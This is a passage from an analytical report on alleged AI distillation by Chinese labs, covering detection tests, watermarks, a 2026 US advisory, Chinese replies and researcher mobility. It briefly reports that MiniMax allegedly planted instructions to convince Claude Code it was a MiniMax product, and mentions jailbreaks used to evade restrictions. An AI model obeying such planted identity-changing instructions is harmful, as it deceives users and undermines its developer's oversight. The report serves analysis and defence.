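Their method compares the suspect with an earlier version of the same model. The researchers put public questions to several possible teachers and measure the surprise of each teacher's answers under both versions, meaning the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of one). A teacher's score is the surprise under the earlier version minus the surprise under the suspect. If an answer has a surprise of 1.2 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the suspect, the teacher scores 0.3 on it. The researchers report distillation only if the leading teacher beats the runner-up by more than a set threshold and the same teacher wins on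 two different sets of questions.

| | Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Earlier-version test (Rawat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis the test tries to reject | The suspect is independent of the owner's training run | The leading teacher's advantage is no larger than the threshold |
| Statistic | Rank correlation between a passage's place in training and the probability the suspect assigns to it | Leading teacher's average score minus the runner-up's |
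| Access needed | The owner's training data in order; token probabilities from the suspect, or estimates from its replies | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version; the teachers' answers, including their reasoning |
| Sample | 41 models built from the owner's weights; 100,000 to 5 million passages per test | 19 students made for the study and 7 public ones; about 200 questions per set |
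| Links found | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases | 13 of 19, and 6 of the 7 public models |
| False alarms | Known in advance: 1 per cent of unrelated models fall below a p-value of 0.01 | With the true teacher left out: 0 of 19 if it had helped set the threshold, 5 of 19 if not; 0 of 7 for public models |

The developers of the seven public models had openly used DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher, so the researchers knew which teacher the test should identify. When they hid R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, they couldn't identify it as the teacher of any of the seven. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o1, the model DeepSeek is most often suspected of copying.

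The results for disputed models are therefore uncertain. The test ranked R1 well ahead of other candidates as the likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was released two months after R1. Among R1's own possible teachers, o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top. R1 also shared o1's preference for unusual typographic characters, but the measured effect was roughly 13 to 16 times as large as in four student models known to have learned from o1. Something besides distillation may have contributed, such as the use of a much older DeepSeek model as R1's earlier version. The test also ranked R1 and QwQ as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, which has no suitable earlier version. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. They are consistent with OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, which DeepSeek denies, but are far from proving it.

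Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained their own models with and without a teacher's reasoning to learn how distilled models differ from independent ones. They identified every distilled suspect at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but they tested only one small teacher and one type of student.

### What a p-value can prove

Suppose a developer shuffled five documents before training, and a suspect model assigns them steadily rising probabilities in the shuffled order. Five documents can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. If the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's, every arrangement is equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 120, or about 0.008. This is the p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models are unrelated. The probability that the models are unrelated is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible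 a link was before the test.

A very small p-value can come from a very faint pattern if the sample is large enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 passages gives a p-value of about 0.16, which could easily be chance. The same correlation across a million passages gives about 10⁻²³, which is far stronger evidence that the pattern exists, even though the pattern is just as faint.

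A significant result doesn't show how much a developer copied. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

A p-value also doesn't show who did the copying. Kuditipudi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ linking a research model to a different training set from the one in its documentation. They think someone probably mislabelled the file. If a test linked a Chinese model to Claude, the lab could have got Claude's answers through its own accounts, from a reseller or from a public dataset. The result would support a claim of transfer, but it would not be evidence of whether a government knew.

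A p-value also depends on the test's assumptions. The similarity test that wrongly linked two separate models gave a p-value of about 0.00001 because it assumed that unrelated models don't resemble each other that closely. The training-order test is safer because the owner did the shuffling and knows it was random.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

A teacher's developer can make detection easier by watermarking its text, using a secret key to favour certain words too slightly for a reader to notice. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the key's owner can test for it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for this effect, even when the test questions differed from the training data.

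Detection is harder when the owner can only query the student. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 students of 24 designs in this way. With one type of watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its method detected 45 per cent of them, compared with 1.3 per cent for an older method. At a looser false-alarm rate of 1 in 20, it detected at least 96 per cent of the students of one design, whichever of four teachers they had learned from.

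*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a student model can acquire a detectable mark from a teacher that only scores its answers. This matters because Anthropic says some Chinese labs used Claude as a grader. Further training weakened the mark but didn't remove it, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic's watermarking commitment covers models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The copying campaigns Anthropic has described in most detail ended before then, so the new watermark can't confirm them. Customers will also publish marked text on the web, so a faint mark in a future model could come from web pages in its training data.

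### How much ability passes on

Small experiments show that distillation can work with very little data. Rawat and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and its score on competition maths problems rose from 39.8 to as much as 53.4 per cent. A similar number of answers from Llama 3.3, without written-out reasoning, raised the score only to about 43 per cent. These results somewhat overstate how well distillation works, because the study kept only the 19 of 24 student models that had improved.

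Training a model on a stronger model's answers doesn't always improve it. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models got worse at maths after training on everyday chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

A student's size also affects how closely it matches its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with students that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. On AIME, a demanding maths competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. On graduate-level science questions, the larger student trailed R1 by about nine points. From several kinds of evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute. It doubts that the reduction is as much as tenfold, roughly the compute gap between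 some Chinese labs and the leading American ones.

### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

Anthropic says that Chinese firms' progress depends in significant part on distillation, and some American officials call it the core of those firms' strategy. Several people who build open models disagree. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not think distillation was crucial to the labs' abilities. Anthropic has since reported far larger volumes, though not all of that traffic was copying.

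The sceptics' main argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the results and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to come from the model itself, so another model's answers help little at this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that most of the big gains now come from reinforcement learning and that copied answers mainly provide a cheap start. Its evidence is that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no copied reasoning. DeepSeek accepts, however, that the underlying model had been trained on AI-written text from the web, which weakens this evidence.

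In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert responds to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation was becoming more important. Lambert thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of a model's final performance as labs do more reinforcement learning, although it remains useful when a lab enters a new field. He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Both sceptics work on models that learn from other models' outputs, so they have an interest here, as Anthropic does.

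The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies. If Epoch AI is roughly right, distillation saves a lab a lot of compute, which helps companies that can't buy enough chips. But a lab still needs its own engineers and reinforcement learning to turn copied answers into a leading model. No one has published a comparison of a leading Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, so claims about how far behind these labs would be without those outputs are guesses.

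## What intelligence agencies and officials have asserted in public

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Nobody has shown how far behind Chinese AI labs would be without American models. The agencies may have evidence that no company or researcher could collect, but they rarely publish it, so outsiders have to judge such claims by their exact wording and by whatever details they can check.

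### Likelihood, confidence and hidden sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets rules for how analysts express uncertainty. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns a range of probabilities to each term of likelihood.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
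| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, which is separate from likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Suppose a single informant with a mixed record says that a ministry knows about a smuggling ring. An analyst might put the chance at 65 per cent but have low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate completely. Another analyst, with dozens of intercepted messages that mostly point the same way, might also say 65 per cent but with much more confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse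 the two.

Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, separate intelligence from assumptions and consider other explanations, but the public seldom sees this work. American law makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods. If the NSA quoted an email from a Chinese lab to a ministry, both would learn that it was reading their messages and would change how they communicate. A human source who was exposed could be imprisoned or killed. Because of this secrecy, an agency can publish the same sentence whether it has intercepted an order or made a reasonable guess.

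It is also unclear how strictly any public document follows the table. The directive does not cover purely law-enforcement information, and CISA is not an intelligence agency. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. In their experience, analysts use "likely" because it reads better than a percentage. The best available reading of "likely" in an American assessment is therefore 55 to 80 per cent, though this is uncertain.

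### What the joint advisory alleges

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (which Anthropic calls Zhipu) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

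The agencies make some unusually specific claims. They say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax planted instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also reports an allegation that StepFun ran pools of employee accounts and spread its requests across them. If true, this is good evidence that the company organised the activity, since a few curious engineers would be unlikely to build such a system.

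The agencies evidently had sources besides Anthropic. They accuse StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's September list of seven labs, and omit Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. They also describe requests to OpenAI's and Google's models, which Anthropic's logs could not record. But the advisory is not wholly independent of the companies. According to SecureWorld, it cites industry disclosures about networks running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it repeats the claim that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic published that claim in February. On such points the agencies may be passing on what a company told them, in which case the advisory and the company's statement are a single source.

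Parts of the advisory fit poorly with its charge of unauthorised access. It says Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, but that is an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. The agencies also stress the firms' use of "transfer stations", proxy services that hide where a request comes from. Lawfare describes a much wider range of customers for these services, including professors, students and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Traffic through a transfer station shows that someone is avoiding Anthropic's restrictions, but that person may only want cheap help with programming.

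The agencies support the word "core" by citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. They are inferring how much the firms depended on the data from how much they collected. "Billions of tokens" is a vague measure of scale, and as with Anthropic's counts of exchanges, volume alone doesn't show how much a model gained. The advisory gives no measurement of how much worse any of the six firms' models would be without the data.

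The agencies also say that DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the sharpest line in the document. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying about 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in its technical report that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many news stories dropped that qualification. The agencies are right that $5.6 million was not the full cost of building the model, but as SecureWorld points out, they offer no accounting of their own, so it remains unknown whether the distilled data cost thousands of dollars or millions.

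### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies describe the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness" in the summary and "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government" in the section on attribution. On ODNI's scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance that the government knew. Neither passage gives a level of confidence or a source, or names an official or ministry. SecureWorld reviewed the advisory and found no direct evidence in it of state direction or coordination. It describes government awareness as an inference.

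Saying that officials knew of the practice is a much weaker claim than saying they directed it, and an official who knew might even have disapproved. SecureWorld reports that the transfer stations get around Chinese restrictions on access as well as American ones, which a government running the campaigns would have little need to do. The advisory's wording is consistent with the six firms having acted entirely for commercial reasons.

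The agencies also don't date the claim, and its meaning depends heavily on the date. By April 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington was publicly rejecting American accusations of distillation, so Chinese officials certainly knew about the accusations by then, whether or not they believed them. It would be far more revealing if a ministry had known about distillation in late 2024, before OpenAI raised its suspicions about R1.

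The agencies may have reasoned from circumstances. Six prominent firms allegedly did this for nearly two years in a country whose government watches its technology companies closely, and it would be surprising if nobody in Beijing had noticed. That argument is plausible, but it rests on opportunity, like the one from Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. The agencies may instead have a conclusive intercepted message. Their published wording is compatible with both possibilities.

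The document's purpose partly explains the gap. The agencies wrote it to help American AI companies detect and hinder distillation. They advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, make answers to suspected copiers subtly less useful, and share intelligence. A company can do all this without knowing what Beijing knew. The advisory also supports a policy. SecureWorld notes that it refers to two White House memoranda, one specifically about "adversarial distillation", and the agencies warn of a threat to American technological leadership. ODNI's rules require analysts to keep their judgements free of policy preferences. Nothing public shows that the advisory broke this rule, but a document that argues for a response is harder to read as a neutral estimate.

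### Checking the model list against release dates

One of the advisory's claims can be checked against public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve named American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve American models came out later.

However, DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names. For each American model, the table shows the first of these versions released at least four weeks later. Four weeks is a generous minimum for collecting answers and training on them.

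| American model | Release | First V3 or R1 version at least four weeks later | Within "late 2024 to mid-2025"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 17 April 2025 | R1-0528 | Yes |
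| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 | Arguably |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (22 September 2025) | Doubtful |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Doubtful |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

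Later versions therefore solve half of the problem, because DeepSeek could have used every model on the list if "R1 and V3" means both families of models up to the end of 2025. That reading is a little strained, since the agencies describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025". It also doesn't explain the period they give for the distillation. DeepSeek could not have collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, because Anthropic hadn't released it yet, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fit only if "mid-2025" extends well into August. At least one date or model name in the agencies' sentence must be wrong.

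The entry on MiniMax has a similar oddity, but this one can be fully explained. The agencies say that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, about three weeks after M2 came out. However, MiniMax released an update to M2, called M2.1, in December, which fits both the model name and the period the agencies gave.

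The most likely explanation for the DeepSeek error is something like an editor adding newer models to the list without changing the dates above it. The error doesn't show that DeepSeek never queried these models. But it does matter for the claim that drew the most attention, which is that DeepSeek copied American models to build R1, the model that startled investors in January 2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on this list were certainly available in time, and the list leaves out o1, the model DeepSeek is most suspected of copying to build R1. For the original R1, the advisory adds little to OpenAI's existing accusation, which DeepSeek has denied.

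### The White House memo and China's replies

The advisory followed two earlier statements from the Trump administration. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, published a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation. In the passage that Lawfare quotes, he accuses "foreign entities, principally based in China". Headlines from Axios (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and ASIS International (*U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*) presented this as an accusation against the country. An entity based in China can be a private company, so the memo's wording supports a claim of transfer but not the state direction that the headlines suggest.

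Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. Both claims resemble what American companies had already disclosed in February, when Anthropic alone reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three firms. Press accounts of the memo and the cable don't mention the government independently confirming the companies' findings, though it may have done so.

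Axios also reports that Kratsios suggested the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation, which is in tension with the later advisory. If distillation is the core of the six firms' strategy, effective blocking should visibly slow their progress, so "core" was too strong if they keep improving at the same rate after losing access. This would test the claim better than any count of tokens, but only if outsiders could tell that the blocking had succeeded.

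China's government has answered each accusation, mostly by attacking the accusers' motives. PC Gamer reported that the embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander" and said China takes the protection of intellectual property seriously. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions, and China's commerce ministry responded. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, points out a tension in that response, which flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the government would have less need to argue the second if it were sure of the first.

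The September replies rely more on the argument that distillation is normal. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson calls distillation "a neutral technical means" and says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson threatens "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese firms. The comparison with American companies doesn't answer the charge that Chinese labs used false accounts, because nobody needs a false account to use China's open models. The statement also doesn't address whether Chinese officials knew what the labs were doing.

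The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). An embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called it a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six firms immediately responded to requests for comment. Silence on the day of an accusation is common and proves nothing, but it leaves the public without the firms' own accounts of their traffic.

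### Claims that DeepSeek and Alibaba help the military

Officials have also claimed that two of these firms help China's armed forces. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond making its models freely available. As evidence, the official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the PLA's procurement records. Reuters could not verify that figure, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

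The evidence cited does not show that DeepSeek helped "willingly", the central word in the official's claim. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military buyer can ask a supplier for a system that runs on them without DeepSeek learning of the purchase. Procurement notices can show that a state body wanted or used the model. To show that DeepSeek chose to help, the official would have needed evidence such as a contract with the company or a record of its engineers working for the PLA.

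The accusation against Alibaba emerged in November 2025, when the Financial Times described a White House memo that claimed, citing declassified intelligence, that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper said it could not independently verify this. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and blamed a "rogue voice" who wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. Declassified intelligence is a more substantial basis than an unnamed official's word, but the public has seen only a newspaper's description of it and so cannot tell whether it documents an operation or reports an analyst's inference.

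The Chinese embassy's denial was narrower than Alibaba's. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, as quoted by SpaceDaily, said that the government would never require companies to collect or provide data "located in foreign countries in violation of local laws". This covers only compulsion, and doesn't address data stored in China or help that a company gives voluntarily. The memo's main charge concerned technical support.

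### The warnings of November 2026

The claims became much broader in November 2026, when the Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reported that American authorities believed Beijing was mobilising government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and semiconductor technology. The story relies heavily on the Wall Street Journal and names no American official or document as the source of this claim. It supports the claim with cases and numbers, several of which are weaker evidence than they appear.

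The story includes the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. It mentions his arrest and the documents he took, but not that a judge had acquitted him of economic espionage in August. It also lists the White House's April accusation and Anthropic's February one as separate items, although the White House's may depend on Anthropic's. Another case, about a couple who photographed a naval base and a list of navy recruits, has no connection with AI.

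The numbers have similar problems. A European intelligence agency estimates that China employs about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. But that includes staff of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, so the total gives little idea of how many people seek foreign technology. The story also attributes to the FBI an estimate that Chinese state-backed hackers outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one. Over a million Americans work in cybersecurity, so the estimate implies that China has more than 50 million such hackers. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress only that Chinese hackers outnumbered the FBI's own cyber staff by 50 to one.

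MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has stated more definitely that a foreign state received something, and has described how. In September 2026, according to The Korea Daily, MI5 said that a research institution linked to China had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence agencies. MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have contributed without knowing it. The value of what was passed on is harder to judge, because academics publish much of their work and Chinese intelligence could have read those papers anyway.

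The New York Times published the most serious allegation on 21 November. According to the summary in The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has run a campaign for at least two years to overcome Western export controls. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, reportedly leads the campaign, which includes helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The Times attributed these claims to current and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

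If those officials are right, the claim belongs at the top of the scale, because an intelligence service would have knowingly helped to arrange transfers. Agreement among officials on three continents is stronger evidence than one anonymous source, but weaker than independent accounts would be, because allied services share intelligence and the officials could all be repeating one original report. The summary mentions no document establishing the working group and no shipment that the group arranged.

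A day earlier, the same newspaper had made a narrower claim with firmer evidence. Using corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, it traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies associated with the family or business partners of Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Some of the money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The reporters also found extensive but mostly indirect links between the family's companies and state-owned defence contractors that supply the PLA. They acknowledged that they had not established whether the PLA had used computing power from those data centres. China has called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

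## Research papers and career records: how know-how moves lawfully

Intelligence agencies keep most of their evidence secret, but anyone can look up who wrote a research paper and where they have worked. Most engineers who change employers use their own names, unlike North Korea's remote workers, and break no law. Most researchers who publish their methods also break no law. Know-how moves both to and from China through published research and job changes.

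### Chinese researchers in America

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study that found 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Any of them could return to China with what they have learned.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that takes about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three worked in other countries. Because the sample is small, the true share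 who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent.

The ten who went to China were influential. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Other prominent moves have followed. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December.

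Sheehan and Zhuang's method misses anyone who left before 2019 and anyone who never came. The number who never came seems to be growing. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

American prosecutions meant to stop theft may have increased the lawful movement of know-how by encouraging some researchers to leave, although few people in this sample did. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

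### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the people listed as authors on DeepSeek's research papers. They took each author's past employers and universities from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

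| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers who then leave. Their conclusion seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's because the two studies chose their people differently. Imagine 1,000 Chinese researchers at American institutions, of whom 100 go home and 40 of those join the same company. A study of the thousand would find that 90 per cent stayed. A study of the company would find 40 people with American experience, all of whom left, and it would find the same 40 if the original group had numbered 10,000. DeepSeek's author lists can therefore show how much the company relied on American training, but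 not how well America keeps the people it trains.

The update reports that 70.3 per cent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. Because these people wrote papers for a Chinese company, it is more surprising that about 30 per cent did not.

Mistaken identity probably explains some of it. OpenAlex builds each profile from the papers it assigns to a name, and warns that it sometimes merges different people into one. This happens easily with Chinese names, because many distinct names share a spelling in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, give the example of "Zhang, Zhiguo", whose papers listed three unrelated sets of institutions and probably belonged to three people.

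The 2025 study shows signs of the same problem. Its list of American institutions connected with DeepSeek's authors includes the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a charity for infants, and Boston Children's Hospital, which it lists as an author's current affiliation. It also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States during his career, although published accounts of him place his education and businesses in China.

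The core team provides a rough check on the data. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston counted 31 people credited on all five DeepSeek papers, and the update counts 31 credited on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so the two groups should be the same people. Yet the number of them with no recorded affiliation outside China fell from 14 to 10. Four may have taken up foreign posts during the year while still working on DeepSeek's models, but a change in the database is more likely.

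Merged profiles would exaggerate both the authors' American experience and their citation counts. Other errors understate American experience, since OpenAlex doesn't record a master's degree in California if the student published nothing there. The true share of authors who never left China could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figure of about half.

Even a perfect career record would show only that a researcher had contact with others and a chance to learn from them. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the first study, 31 had them for a single year. Any of those 31 might have come home with a valuable unpublished technique, or with only what was already in print. The 2025 study describes these careers as a "strategic national investment" in which China sends promising researchers abroad. That implies the state directed them, but a list of past employers doesn't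 show who paid for anyone's studies or why they returned.

### What talent programmes offer and require

Governments can pay people to come. China's best-known talent programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists abroad salaries, research money and help with housing to work in China full-time or for part of the year. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000.

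According to the Justice Department, Wuhan University of Technology promised the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. In return, he was to work for the university at least nine months a year, which could include training its students, applying for patents and publishing in its name.

Someone who carried out those duties would certainly move know-how to China. But much of it might be knowledge that the scientist was free to share, and Lieber was convicted of lying about the arrangement and of related tax and banking offences, not of passing on secrets. Membership alone is weaker evidence than a contract, because some recruits contribute little. An application, such as the one Linwei Ding prepared in Shanghai, shows only what the applicant was willing to promise. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 likewise treats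 a programme's terms as relevant, as well as its sponsor. Those terms include requirements to hand over intellectual property without permission and to conceal the arrangement.

### China's limits on its own engineers

Beijing also worries about losing people. It has reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, amid fears that Western companies were poaching them, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail story reprinted by ChinaTechNews. The restrictions grew in September 2026, according to the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026). It reports that start-up founders, and leading researchers and managers at firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, need permission from the central authorities even for short private trips, and that the limits now cover their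 spouses and children.

Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials bar people from leaving the country on suspicion of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security".

If these reports are accurate, the Chinese government considers what private employees know too important for the country to lose. Travel restrictions are more direct evidence of state power over AI companies than a party cell is. They still don't show that the government has obtained the knowledge, since it can stop an engineer from flying to San Francisco without learning what the engineer knows. The restrictions also limit what China learns from abroad, because people who stay home miss the conferences and conversations where they would hear what foreign laboratories are trying.

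### What a paper gives a rival

A rival who reads a paper learns which idea worked and roughly how well, and so doesn't have to test many others. Sometimes the most useful information is that something is possible, because a manager can then justify spending money on it.

DeepSeek's report on its V3 model is fairly detailed by the industry's standards. It describes the model's design and gives the chip time and the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, so a reader can judge whether they could afford something similar. But it leaves out the text itself, some of the decisions about which text to keep, and the number of designs that failed before this one succeeded.

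Papers often leave out engineering detail as well, such as the software that restarts a training run after a chip breaks. Such detail is tedious to write up and valuable to competitors. Much of what Ding copied from Google was this kind of detail. A company can fill in many of these gaps by hiring one of a paper's authors.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998 that became one of the most important AI labs in the world. Its best-known paper, published in 2015, introduced ResNet, a way of training much deeper neural networks than had been practical before, which developers everywhere adopted. Kaiming He, one of the paper's four authors, went to Facebook and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another, Sun Jian, became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company. The New York Times reported in *Microsoft Debates What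 to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024) that Megvii has contributed to China's national surveillance system. Other former staff of the Beijing lab hold senior positions at SenseTime and DeepSeek.

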